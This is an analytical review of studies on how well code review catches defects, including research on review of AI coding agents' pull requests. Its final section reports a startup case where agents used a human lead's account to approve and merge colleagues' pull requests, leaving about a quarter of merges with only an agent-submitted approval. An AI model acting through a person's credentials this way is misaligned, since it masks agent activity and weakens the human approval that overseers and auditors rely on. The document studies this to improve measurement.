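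Their headline result is that directories with poor participation may have up to five additional defects. It comes from Qt 5.0 directories where authors alone had approved at least 84% of the changes, so it provides little evidence about rubber stamps from colleagues. The researchers also rounded every positive prediction up to a whole number, so 4.1 defects would become five and 0.1 would become one. They warn that a typical Qt 5.1 directory can expect a defect once 13% of its changes lack discussion, but the model may have predicted only slightly more than zero defects at that threshold.

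### Tracing a defect to the change that introduced it

We can't tell from a count of defects per directory which review missed them. If a bug has been in Qt for five years and someone fixes it the month after a release, it counts against the reviews that preceded that release.

In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues instead traced defects to individual changes at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. They used an algorithm called SZZ, which works backwards from a fix. Suppose that in March a developer at the online shop adds a discount for orders of more than €100. In June a customer complains that an order of exactly €100 got no discount, and another developer changes "more than" to "at least". SZZ recognizes the fix by the bug number in its commit message. For each line that the fix removed or replaced, it finds the last commit before the fix that touched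 the line. It ignores commits made after the customer's complaint and labels the rest "bug-inducing". The March change gets the label, and the researchers conclude that its reviewer missed a bug.

SZZ can identify the wrong change as the source of a bug. For example, if someone re-indented the faulty line after the bug was introduced, SZZ selects the re-indentation. Kononenko and colleagues checked 429 of the changes SZZ had selected by hand and found that 39 (9%) had altered only formatting, comments or blank lines.

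SZZ also misses bugs that developers fix only by adding code, because the fix leaves no old line to trace. The missing "break" statement in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment is a bug of this kind. SZZ can't find bugs that nobody has noticed or fixed yet, either.

The largest error in the Mozilla data probably came from using bug numbers to identify bug fixes. Mozilla tracked bugs, feature requests and documentation in one system, and the researchers treated every commit with a number as a bug fix. About 80% of the commits had one. A developer who extended a sound function to add a feature could therefore make the original change look buggy.

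The study's best-known figure, that 54% of reviews missed a bug, is therefore probably much too high. Two earlier studies labelled 30% and 42% of Mozilla's changes as bug-inducing. The manual check doesn't remove this doubt, because all 39 errors it found were cosmetic edits, and it seems not to have covered whether the later "fix" had fixed anything.

The comparisons between reviews may still be informative if the errors affect all kinds of changes about equally. The data covers 28,127 reviews from 2013, after the researchers removed the largest 5% of commits. They controlled for size, number of files and other technical factors. By a rough calculation from their coefficients, doubling the size of a change raised the chance that its reviewer missed a bug by 7 percentage points, while doubling the number of people in the discussion lowered it by 9 points.

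Doubling the number of comments from the reviewer, however, raised it by just under 1 point. The effect was tiny and statistically significant only for Mozilla as a whole and for Firefox, but it is the opposite of what anyone using a reviewer's comment count as a measure of depth would expect. Reviewers with more requests waiting also missed slightly more bugs. The models explained only 12% to 17% of the variation, so none of them could reliably identify a bad review.

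### Results across thousands of GitHub projects

*Code review regression analysis of open source GitHub projects* (Thompson and Wagner) provides the data and code for a much broader study of 3,126 projects, which Thompson (2017) extends in *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security*. Projects that merged fewer pull requests without review tended to have fewer reported issues and fewer security bugs. Projects with more inline comments per pull request also had fewer issues overall, but comments had no detectable relationship with security bugs.

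These comparisons are between whole projects, and they use reported issues as a rough proxy for defects. An issue on GitHub can be a feature request or a question, and a popular project will receive more of both. Thompson estimated security bugs by training a neural network to predict what share of a project's issues concerned security, with an error of about 4%. If that means 4 percentage points, the error could exceed the true share in a project with few security bugs.

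Thompson also compared projects that had started reviewing partway through their history with projects that hadn't. Starting review may have reduced security issues in projects already prone to them, but it may also have increased the total number of issues reported. One possible reason for the increase is that projects often adopt review when they are getting busier, and busier projects attract more reports.

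### The replication on Qt and Chrome

*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) presents the most serious challenge. Krutauz and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), which is a longer version of the Qt, VTK and ITK study and also covers reviewers' expertise. They reused the Qt data from the 2015 paper and added six releases of Google's Chrome browser.

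Review measures added very little explanatory power. The full regressions explained 62% of the variation in defects in Qt 5.0 and 66% in Qt 5.1, compared with 61% and 64% without review measures. The results for individual measures were also unstable. Rushed reviews were among the strongest predictors of defects in Qt 5.1, but the original study had dropped them from its Qt 5.0 model because they overlapped too much with other measures. Discussion length was significant in both Qt releases but not in Chrome. McIntosh, whom the researchers consulted, said he didn't believe review measures could outweigh traditional ones such as size and earlier defects.

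This finding undermines the use of review measures to predict defects, since a manager who already knows a directory's size and defect history learns almost nothing more from its review statistics. The finding is weaker evidence that careless review is harmless, because careless review may be one reason for the defect history. Suppose a team has skimmed every change to its payment code for years. That code will have many past defects as well as shallow recent reviews, and in a regression the past defects can account for nearly all of the new ones. Removing the review measures would then hardly affect the fit, even if skimming had caused the defects.

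Krutauz and colleagues also dropped a measure from the Chrome regressions because it overlapped too much with other predictors. That measure, changes without discussion, had the best record in the original study.

They did include it in a second analysis using a Bayesian network, which maps how the measures depend on each other. When they combined every release of both projects, only earlier defects, directory size and the number of occasional contributors were directly linked to later defects. In the network for Qt alone, changes without discussion were also directly linked to later defects. Of the Qt directories with at least two such changes, 41% had a later defect, compared with 7% of those with none. Activity could explain part of this gap because the measure is a count. A busy directory is more likely to have two undiscussed changes, and it also has more changes that could introduce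 a defect.

A lack of review discussion has some support as a warning sign in Qt but no direct link to defects in Chrome. The evidence for review speed is weaker because it varies between releases even within Qt.

### Why close review can look harmful

In Chrome 39, 18% of directories with fewer than ten reviews had a later defect, compared with 70% of directories with 36 or more. This is probably because the heavily reviewed directories had more changes, and each change could introduce a bug.

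Comparing individual changes doesn't remove the problem, because reviewers choose where to spend their attention. Suppose a team makes 200 risky changes and 800 routine ones, and close review halves the chance of a defect in both groups:

| | Closely reviewed | Later defects | Lightly reviewed | Later defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky changes | 180 | 36 (20%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Routine changes | 100 | 2 (2%) | 700 | 28 (4%) |
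| All changes | 280 | 38 (14%) | 720 | 36 (5%) |

Overall, the closely reviewed changes fail nearly three times as often, even though close review made each of them less likely to fail. Someone who saw only the bottom row might therefore advise the team to review less.

An analyst who knew which changes were risky could compare the rows separately and get the right answer. Size helps identify risky changes, but a reviewer may slow down over a ten-line change because it affects how the shop stores card numbers, which the analyst can't tell from the line count. This could explain why more comments from Mozilla's reviewers were associated with more missed bugs. Kononenko and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who comments a lot may be worried about the fix.

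Selection can also make review look more effective than it is. Nine directories of Qt's serial port code had little review and many defects, but developers had written much of that code in an experimental area with looser rules. If they also tested it less, a regression would attribute to missing review some defects that came from missing tests.

### RADAR's low incident rate

Meta's RADAR system shows how large these selection effects can be. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how RADAR approves and merges some diffs without a human reviewer. RADAR first excludes sensitive code and sources with a poor record. A model then scores how likely each remaining diff is to cause an incident, and a language model reads the code and must rate its confidence that the code is safe at least 8 out of 10. Some routine transformations skip these last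 two checks because engineers have already vetted the transformation itself.

By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720 of them. The diffs it reviewed had one-third the revert rate of other diffs and one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

RADAR chose diffs that looked safe, so these figures don't show that removing human reviewers makes code up to 50 times safer. For code written by people, its default setting considers only the 5% of diffs with the lowest risk scores. For bulk changes by Meta's coding agent, each set of instructions must have gone 60 days without causing an incident, and even the most trusted sets are limited to the half of diffs with the lowest risk scores.

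The risk score alone could account for a large difference. Adams and colleagues give an example in which it flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 1,000 diffs caused ten incidents, the 100 flagged diffs would account for six and the other 900 for four. The unflagged diffs would have about one-thirteenth the incident rate of the flagged ones, even if everyone reviewed both groups in the same way. Meta built the score mainly to predict incidents, which may also be why the gap is much wider for incidents than for reverts.

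Adams and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a causal estimate. They also calculate both rates over all the diffs that RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't merge, so the figures don't describe automatic approvals alone. Domain experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. Their judgment addresses the right question, but it relies on people guessing afterwards what a colleague would have noticed.

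Meta could learn more by comparing diffs close to the risk cutoff. Those just below it can merge automatically, while those just above it go to a person, and the two groups should be almost equally risky. If the automatically approved diffs caused no more incidents than the others, that would be good evidence that human review added little to the safety of such changes.

### Checking the reviewed code again

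Another way to reduce the selection problem is to compare the first and last versions of each file in a review. Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2019) did this in *On The Effect Of Code Review On Code Smells* for 21,879 reviews in seven Java projects. They measured "code smells", signs of poor design such as a class that does too many jobs. Reviews with more activity and participation were more likely to reduce code smells.

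Each file serves as its own baseline, so a file that started out badly designed doesn't by itself make its review look bad. But the researchers read 365 cases where a smell had become less severe and found that in 95% of them, the improvement was a side effect of changes reviewers had requested for other reasons. The method also measures only what changed before the merge, so it can't show what reviewers missed.

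To find missed defects, someone has to inspect the code again. The retro-inspections that Yang and colleagues studied do this, but they can't measure how often ordinary review lets serious problems through, because managers choose the projects. They pick some because the code keeps causing trouble and others because it supports core business functions.

A random sample would fix that. A team could draw 100 silent approvals and 100 approvals with comments, matched on size and type of change, and have an expert review the merged code without knowing which group each change came from. The expert shouldn't see the comments either, because their absence may suggest that the first reviewer was careless. If the expert found serious defects in 12 of the silent group and 5 of the other, silence would look like a useful warning sign, but chance could still explain the difference. With 300 in each group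 and the same defect rates, chance would be a much less likely explanation. The team could later use the same sample to calibrate an automatic detector.

Experts miss defects too, so the most controlled method is to plant known ones. Thompson describes an experiment in which Edmundson and colleagues asked people to inspect a web application with known and added security flaws. No reviewer found all of them, and more experienced reviewers weren't significantly better. Reviewers who found more real flaws also tended to report more false ones (correlation 0.39). A high comment count can therefore reflect both skill and a readiness to flag anything suspicious.

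Researchers could test the proxies directly by planting defects in code, recording each reviewer's viewing time and comments, and checking which of these predicted whether the reviewer found the defects. However, reviewers who know they are in an experiment may read more carefully than usual. Planting defects in real pull requests would avoid this problem, but someone would have to make sure that none of the defects were merged.

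The defect studies of Qt, Mozilla, GitHub and Chrome all predate today's coding agents, so even their better-supported findings may not carry over to agents' code. Developers may give agents easier tasks and approve the results without comment, which would keep the defect rate low for the same reason as at Meta. Researchers would also have to decide whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-authored pull requests get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

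## What the measures show where agents write many of the changes

Most agent-authored pull requests on public GitHub show no visible sign that a person reviewed them. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev's curated subset and found that 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had reviews only from AI agents and other bots, and 15.9% had reviews involving people.

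These figures probably understate how much people reviewed. Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, including those that were approved. They also analyzed 39,122 comments, exactly the number of general comments in the subset, so they seem to have left out its inline comments and formal reviews. If so, a pull request that a colleague approved after writing six inline comments would count as unreviewed unless somebody also posted a general comment.

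A few repositories strongly influence the totals. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* that 22 repositories supplied half of the pull requests, and one of them, mochilang/mochi, supplied 8,913. If nobody reviewed those 8,913, people took part in 21.7% of the rest.

Comparing agents' and people's pull requests is fairer within repositories that have both. Duma and colleagues did this for 9,616 agent and 5,574 human pull requests. They first removed 1,044 pull requests, about 16% of the human group, because bots or agents had written them.

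| Recorded review, shared repositories | Agent PRs | Human PRs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI agents and bots only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI agents | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Any human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People took part about equally often in both groups. In the repositories without human pull requests in the sample, people took part in only 10% of agents' pull requests, which is why the overall figure is so low. Some of these repositories may belong to developers who have no colleague to ask.

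Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or complexity of the changes, so equal participation doesn't show that agents' and people's changes got equal attention. Equal participation would leave more of the agents' code unexamined if agents made larger changes than people, but it would be reassuring if agents mostly made small documentation fixes. Earlier studies disagree about whether agents' or people's pull requests are larger.

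A second study of AIDev, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict these results. It describes 89% of closed agent pull requests (9,799 of 11,048) as human-reviewed. Part of the difference comes from the sample, which covers only repositories with at least 500 stars. Most of it probably comes from the filter, which removed 1,249 pull requests that only bots had reviewed but apparently kept those on which nobody had commented. When Peralta and colleagues read 353 of the rejected pull requests by hand, a third showed neither comments nor failed checks. Of 364 merged ones, 79% showed no revisions in response to feedback and no commits from a reviewer.

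### Comments that steer the agent

When people take part, they often write steering comments, which are instructions to the agent such as "@copilot rebase this branch". These comments show that somebody is managing the task, but not that they have read the change.

Duma and colleagues sorted human comments with a program that searches for text patterns. It first looks for an agent's name together with a command such as "fix", "run" or "update", and labels those comments as steering. It then looks for commands to other automated tools, such as "/rebase". It counts all remaining comments as human review, including "thanks" and "LGTM". The researchers wanted to separate such remarks from real assessments but gave up because the two overlapped too much.

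In the shared repositories, steering made up 25.9% of human comments on agents' pull requests and 1.6% of those on people's. The program that labelled the comments seems accurate enough to support a large difference. Its labels matched a manual check on 96.5% of 800 comments. Of the 400 it had labelled as human review, ten were steering. At that error rate, it would have missed about 100 steering comments on people's pull requests, which would raise their share to about 4%.

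The meaning of the difference is less clear. If a reviewer writes "@copilot fix this, it crashes when the cart is empty", the program classifies the comment as steering because it checks for commands to agents first, even though the reviewer has found a bug. The same comment addressed to a human colleague would count as review. Leaving out inline comments may also have raised the steering share, since reviewers often put detailed criticism next to the relevant line.

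The amount of steering visible in a pull request also depends on the agent. Peralta and colleagues found revisions after feedback, or commits by a reviewer, in 29 of 49 merged Copilot pull requests, but in only one of 167 from Codex. A developer can correct an agent in a private session before the pull request opens, so a pull request that shows little steering may still have followed a long exchange.

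### Unreviewed merges became rarer

AIDev's data ends in the summer of 2025. A study published in July 2026 by Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University followed a different sample for longer, collecting pull requests up to February 2026. They drew 3,000 public repositories with at least ten stars and at least one pull request from an agent and one from a person, and could retrieve 2,860 of them.

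In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests in this sample had no human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human pull requests.

These overall rates count every pull request equally, so they mostly reflect the busiest projects. Suppose nine projects each merge ten agent pull requests and review them all, while a tenth merges 910 and reviews none. The overall rate of unreviewed merges is 91%, but the average of the ten projects' rates is 10% and the median is zero.

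In the real data, too, the median project's share of unreviewed merges was near zero in every month, for both agents' and people's pull requests. But the average across projects for the whole period was 34.5% for agents' pull requests and 30.5% for people's. So the steep fall in the overall rate came from a minority of projects that had been merging agents' work without review.

The share of projects that merged all their agent pull requests without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026, which shows that the decline in unreviewed merging went beyond a few very busy repositories. Those projects may have become stricter, or they may have made up a smaller share of the total as others adopted agents. Tracking only the projects that used agents throughout the period would show whether individual teams changed their habits.

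Teams also seem to have chosen which changes to check. Among projects that merged some work unreviewed, 69% of agents' test changes had no review, compared with 41% of their refactorings and 25% of their bug fixes. For human pull requests, the share ranged only from 8% to 14% across types of change. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects sort agents' changes by perceived risk. Skipping review of tests can be riskier than it looks, because a team that relies on tests to check an agent's code needs to know the tests are sound.

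A project can let software merge a pull request once the required checks pass, so sometimes nobody makes the final decision. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Branco and colleagues, who found that auto-merging was more common for agents' pull requests than for people's, and that it was bimodal, meaning that the values cluster around two levels. If those levels represent projects that auto-merge nearly everything and projects that auto-merge almost nothing, an average describes neither group. Where no approval is required, the time to merge may measure only how long the tests took.

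Merging also slowed. The median agent pull request took about 20 minutes to merge in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026. For human pull requests, the median rose from about five hours to eight. Agent pull requests still merged about three times as fast as human ones, down from more than ten times. More checking could explain the slowdown, but so could longer queues.

### Whether the invoking developer counts as a reviewer

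A pull request counts as reviewed in these figures even if its author is the only person in the discussion. For agents' work, the author is usually the developer who gave the agent its task. The next table shows the average share of merged pull requests across projects, grouped by who took part.

| People in the discussion | Agent PRs | Human PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author or invoking developer | 40.1% | 21.5% |
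| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Independent review can be either rarer or more common for agents' pull requests than for people's, depending on how the analyst treats the second row. If the agent is considered a tool and the developer the author, only the last two rows count as independent review, which gives 25.4% for agents' pull requests and 48.0% for people's. If the agent is considered the author, the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and the agents' figure rises to 65.5%. The figure for people stays at 48.0% because comments on their own code still don't count.

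Both readings are partly right, because a developer can catch mistakes in code an agent wrote but may not notice mistakes in their own instructions. Suppose the developer at the online shop asks an agent for a discount on orders of "more than €100", sees that the code does exactly that, and approves it. A colleague might ask whether an order of exactly €100 should get the discount too.

The lower figure is therefore the better measure of whether anyone outside the task has checked a change. A team that also wants to know whether agents' code is merged unread should report the invoking developer's reviews separately, because putting them in either group hides information.

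The 40.1% is uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues classified discussions by who took part in them, so a developer who only told the agent to rebase its branch may count as having examined the change. If they identified authors by account, a developer who invoked an agent and then commented on a pull request from its bot account would have counted as another person, so some of the reviews in the lower rows of the table may also have come from the developers who invoked the agents.

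The difference between agents' and people's pull requests also appeared when the researchers compared the two groups within each of 1,553 projects, so differences between projects don't fully explain it. But a change of method can make the results look much better. When the researchers looked only at reviewed pull requests and took each project one month at a time, they found no author-only reviews in roughly half of the project-months.

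Fewer changes were merged without review, but reviewers other than the author became only a little more involved. Among the agent pull requests that people reviewed, author-only review became only modestly less common, so most of the improvement came from somebody looking at changes that previously nobody would have reviewed.

### More comments or fewer?

Studies also disagree about whether agents' pull requests draw more discussion than people's. Agarwal and colleagues found that they draw less. Half of the agents' merged pull requests had no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. Only 27.8% of agents' pull requests had more than 20 comments per thousand changed lines, compared with 34.5% of people's.

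That threshold is easy to pass on a small change, since one comment on 40 lines is enough. The groups also seem to differ mainly in whether anyone comments at all. If both percentages refer to all merged pull requests, about 56% of those with any comments passed the threshold in each group.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found that agents' pull requests received more comments than people's, with averages of 2.24 and 1.54. They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with as many human ones from popular Python repositories, balancing the numbers within each repository and period.

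The median pull request received one comment in both groups. A few long discussions, including one with 90 comments, raised the agents' average. The researchers called the overall gap negligible by a standard measure of effect size. Pull requests from Devin, Copilot and Cursor received more comments than people's, Codex's received fewer, and Claude Code's showed no clear difference. A sample with more Codex pull requests could therefore reverse the overall result.

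Comments from bots could explain much of the remaining conflict. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues counted the comments associated with each pull request, apparently including those by bots and agents. The totals that Duma and colleagues report for the shared repositories show how much this can matter:

| Comments per 100 pull requests | Agent PRs | Human PRs |
|---|---|---|
| From anyone | 240 | 179 |
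| From people | 66 | 79 |
| From people, without commands to agents or other tools | 43 | 74 |

Depending on which comments they count, an analyst could use the same records to report that agents' pull requests get a third more comments than people's, or about 40% fewer. The last row is the most relevant to human review depth, although it still includes "LGTM" and leaves out bug reports that reviewers phrased as commands.

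*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. This result also seems to show more scrutiny of agents' work, but the sample leaves out pull requests that nobody discussed, and agents have more of those.

A rough calculation shows that the two findings can both be true. Suppose that 50 of 100 agent pull requests and 62 of 100 human ones draw any discussion, which is close to the shares Agarwal and colleagues found. If discussions of the human pull requests average three rounds, they total 186 rounds. Discussions of the agent pull requests, with 11.8% more rounds each, total only about 168. An extra round may also just mean that the agent misunderstood an instruction and needed it repeated.

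The content of the comments gives a better idea of how closely people read once they engage. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* reports how often reviewers' inline comments name an existing function, file or other item outside the change, which requires some knowledge of the surrounding code. Excluding comments by bots and by the pull request's author, 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests named such an item. A comparison with human pull requests from most of the same repositories found no robust difference. People who comment on agents' code therefore seem to draw on the rest of the project about as often as when they review a colleague's.

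The same paper summarizes a study by Khelifi and colleagues, who found that people intervened in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of pull requests written by people. Together with the comment densities above, this suggests that agents' pull requests are more likely to get no discussion, but not that the discussions they do get are shallower.

Controlling for size would improve these comparisons but would not make them conclusive. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to predict comment counts and time to merge from features visible to reviewers when a pull request opens, including its size. Those features explained only a modest part of the variation. The researchers suggest that reviewers' availability and team habits account for much of the rest.

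Fewer comments would matter less if the agents' code were sound. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used the SZZ algorithm to trace later bug fixes to the pull requests that introduced the bugs. Agents' pull requests were no more likely than people's to introduce a bug, and slightly less likely in the last of four periods. But developers in their sample mostly gave agents repetitive, well-defined tasks such as documentation and tests, where bugs are less likely whoever does the work.

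### Latency as a sign of scrutiny for security changes

Siddiq and colleagues tested whether reviewers examine agents' pull requests more closely when they involve security. They searched the titles and descriptions in AIDev's curated subset for terms such as "password" and "vulnerability", then checked all 2,598 matches by hand and kept 1,293. Security pull requests took a median of 3.9 hours from opening to closing, compared with about seven minutes for the others. They also received an average of 2.5 comments, compared with 1.0 for the others. Projects merged 61.5% of the security pull requests they closed, compared with 77.3% of the others they closed.

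The researchers conclude that reviewers apply heightened scrutiny. Much of the enormous gap in latency, however, comes from which agents did the work. Codex's pull requests usually close within minutes. They make up most of the comparison group, but only 1.3% of them concern security, compared with 10% of Copilot's. The gap is much smaller within each agent's own work:

| Agent | Median for security PRs | Median for other PRs | Ratio |
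|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | 23.8 hours | 7.7 hours | 3.1 |
| Copilot | 18.3 hours | 12.9 hours | 1.4 |
| Claude Code | 5.1 hours | 1.7 hours | 3.0 |
| Cursor | 1.1 hours | 0.9 hours | 1.2 |
| Codex | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 3.5 |

Overall, security pull requests took about 36 times as long. Within each agent's work, they took between 1.2 and 3.5 times as long.

Siddiq and colleagues also controlled for size, but measured it by the number of words in the description. Projects merged security changes about as often as other changes when the description had fewer than 70 words. When descriptions were longer, they merged 53.4% of security changes and 60.2% of the rest. Longer descriptions therefore account for much of the original 16-point gap.

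Description length is an odd proxy for the size of a change, because it varies greatly with the agent writing it. The median description of a security pull request was 42 words for Codex and 336 for Copilot. Grouping pull requests by description length therefore partly groups them by agent, and it doesn't fully account for the amount of code changed. Security pull requests changed an average of 5,301 lines, compared with 1,556 for the others.

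There is still some evidence that security changes get extra scrutiny. Among pull requests with long descriptions, security changes took a median of 16.5 hours to close, compared with 5.7 hours for others. But this measure includes pull requests that were closed without being merged, so one that sat untouched for a week before being rejected would appear to have had a week of scrutiny.

Time to close and merge rate, two proxies for scrutiny, give opposite results when agents' security pull requests are compared with people's. Siddiq and colleagues confirmed 634 human security pull requests from the same repositories, and these took a median of seven hours to close, longer than the agents' did. That suggests reviewers were more careful with people's changes, but the merge rates suggest they were stricter with agents, since projects merged 79.2% of the human pull requests and 61.5% of the agents'.

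The researchers emphasize merge rates. They calculate that a security topic lowered the merge rate by 15.8 percentage points for agents and 4.3 for people, and they interpret the difference as special caution about agents. They didn't adjust that comparison for description length, which had explained much of the agents' gap. The agents' code may also have been worse.

### Inside companies

Many companies require an approval before every merge and have a fixed group of reviewers, so more code can mean longer queues. *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents* (Cross, 2026) summarizes a Harvard working paper, updated in November 2026, that covers more than 725,000 workers at over 700 companies. At companies using coding agents, the number of pull requests rose by 23% and the volume of code by up to 30%. The time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, and formal requests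 for changes nearly doubled from a baseline of 13%. Completed tasks did not rise comparably.

The 49% rise is in latency, which includes waiting, though Cross describes it as a rise in review time. The paper's account of overloaded teams, some of which sent every approval through one senior engineer, suggests that longer queues caused much of the rise.

The summary omits what the researchers compared these companies with, which matters for judging whether agents caused the changes. A growing company might both adopt agents and hire many new developers, whose pull requests take longer to review. The article also recommends code-scanning tools as the remedy, which is a reason for some caution about its emphasis on a review bottleneck.

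These figures are consistent with agents' pull requests merging faster than people's on GitHub. The company figures apparently cover everyone's pull requests, while the GitHub figures compare the two groups. Agents' pull requests can move through the queue faster than people's while making the queue longer for both. Median merge times also rose for both groups in Agarwal and colleagues' data.

The rise in change requests is more informative about depth, because reviewers have to explain what they want changed. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that overloaded reviewers approve everything without scrutiny. It also contrasts with the falling change-request rate that Yu and colleagues found among repeat reviewers of agents' work. They followed individual reviewers in public projects up to mid-2025, while the Harvard data covers whole companies up to August 2026. Reviewers may have become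 stricter in the meantime, or the companies' code may have needed more correction.

Some reviewers may also be requesting more changes while others approve more pull requests without comment, which the average could hide. Reviewsaur found this split in public repositories after 2022. A company could check for it by comparing each reviewer's current rates of change requests and silent approvals with their earlier rates.

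### How agents could change review

Agarwal and colleagues could describe these trends but not explain them, so they studied what developers say about their own work. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and used a language model to label a sample of 3,100. They then used the labels to build, largely by hand, a theory with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them. Most of the paths between factors run through review depth and reviewers' skill.

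Several of the proposed mechanisms affect depth or speed:

- **Load.** When agents produce more code than reviewers can handle, reviewers skim. Those who keep up by reviewing all day may lose the motivation to do it well.
- **Plausible-looking code.** Agents write clean, conventional code, which can lead reviewers to relax and miss bugs that would stand out in messier work.
- **Lost intent.** Nobody may know why the agent chose a particular design. Reviewers then have to reconstruct the reasoning, which slows them down and makes errors harder to recognize even with full attention.
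- **Skepticism.** Reviewers who distrust agents read more closely, catch more and take longer.

A fast approval could come from an overloaded reviewer, one who checked less carefully because the code looked tidy, or a careful one with an easy change. A slow approval could come from skepticism, missing explanations, or time spent waiting in a queue. The same latency figures can therefore support opposite conclusions about how agents have affected review.

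Company policy can also affect speed. Requiring human approval for every change adds delay, while reserving people's attention for risky changes can reduce it. Shallow review may lead to more shallow review, because reviewers who skim learn less about the code and become less able to review the next change.

The theory is a set of proposals. Its sources overrepresent enthusiastic early adopters and companies with products to sell, and language models may have written some of the sources. A survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues gives some support to the idea of lost intent. Respondents said their willingness to review an AI-written pull request depended on a clear scope, an explanation, evidence of testing and a person who would take responsibility for the code.

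A company that records how long reviewers view each change could test some of these explanations. If load is the problem, reviewers should spend less time on comparable changes in busy weeks, whoever wrote them. If plausible-looking code is the problem, reviewers should spend less time on polished changes even in quiet weeks. To tell whether the shorter reviews mattered, the company would also need to count the bugs each reviewer missed.

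## Approvals and comments that agents submit through people's accounts

Every measure so far counts an account's approvals and comments as its owner's own. But a coding agent can run with a developer's login, and GitHub then attributes whatever the agent posts to the developer. Filtering out accounts labelled as bots doesn't remove these posts, because the account belongs to a person, who may also review by hand.

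Suppose the developer at the online shop tells an agent to review a colleague's pull request and approve it if it looks sound. The agent reads the change, writes three paragraphs and approves. GitHub records the review under the developer's name, and the developer isn't the pull request's author. A count of silent approvals would leave out this approval because it has text, and a coverage figure would include it as independent review.

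Vendors differ on whose name goes on an agent's work. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the documentation of four coding tools with their terms of service. Devin commits code under its own bot account. Claude Code can reply to review comments under the developer's account, and only a label in the reply marks it as the agent's. Cursor lets teams set up automations that approve pull requests, which run under the login of whoever configured them until the team moves them to a shared account.

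### The Bashi AI study

Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, measured how often agents acted through a person's account at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software. Manji is the technical lead of a three-person engineering team. Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside review of how it protects customers' data. SOC 2 calls for companies to authorize, test and approve changes but doesn't require a second person to be involved. Bashi AI chose to meet it by requiring someone other than the author to approve each change.

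Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at once. One session reviewed the two engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another merged finished work. None of the agents had a GitHub account, so these sessions used Manji's.

The study covers all 786 pull requests that the team merged in its main product repository between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agent sessions, looking for the commands that opened, approved or merged each pull request. The transcripts go back only to 14 September because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days. Manji checked 30 of the matches by hand and found one error.

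Only 229 of the pull requests carried an explicit mark of agent work. Another 428 came from Manji's account without one, and an agent had opened 330 of the 342 that had transcripts. Together, these 657 pull requests make up 84% of all merges. A researcher who searched only for marks would have found about a third of them.

The team began working under the approval rule on 28 September. From then on, Manji's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and an agent submitted every approval. The same account made 317 merges, and agents or their scripts carried out or scheduled at least 310 of them.

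From 3 October the rule applied without exceptions to the main branch. Leaving out automated dependency updates, the team merged 263 pull requests into it over the next two weeks, and every one had a valid approval from an account other than the author's:

| Account that gave the only valid approval | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Manji's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
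| Manji's, through an agent | An engineer's, with agent marks | 57 |
| Manji's, through an agent | An engineer's, without agent marks | 14 |

The last two rows add up to 71 merges, or 27%, whose only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. An agent also helped write the change in 57 of them. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 had reached the live product.

Manji had made some of the decisions behind these 71 merges personally and had an agent pass them on, and had left others to agents, but kept no record of which were which. The transcripts show that an agent examined the code before approving it, but not whether Manji read it too. Because nobody can now establish who decided, the merges can't be counted as 71 proven cases of missing human judgement.

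Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers to verify that people approved the other 192 merges, so agents may have submitted some of those approvals too. The 27% therefore doesn't measure rubber stamps, and the true share of approvals that agents submitted could be higher.

The results come from one small company. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with an AI's help. The results are good evidence that ordinary approval records can hide a lot of agent activity, but they don't show how common this is elsewhere.

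### The gate check, step by step

GitHub was already enforcing the rule on the main branch, but Manji wanted to test it without relying on that enforcement. The check uses GitHub's stored records and works like this for each merged pull request:

1. Find the last commit in the pull request before the merge.
2. List the approvals that other accounts submitted before the merge. Ignore any approval that GitHub dismissed or that the same reviewer replaced with a later review.
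3. Require at least one remaining approval to name that last commit.
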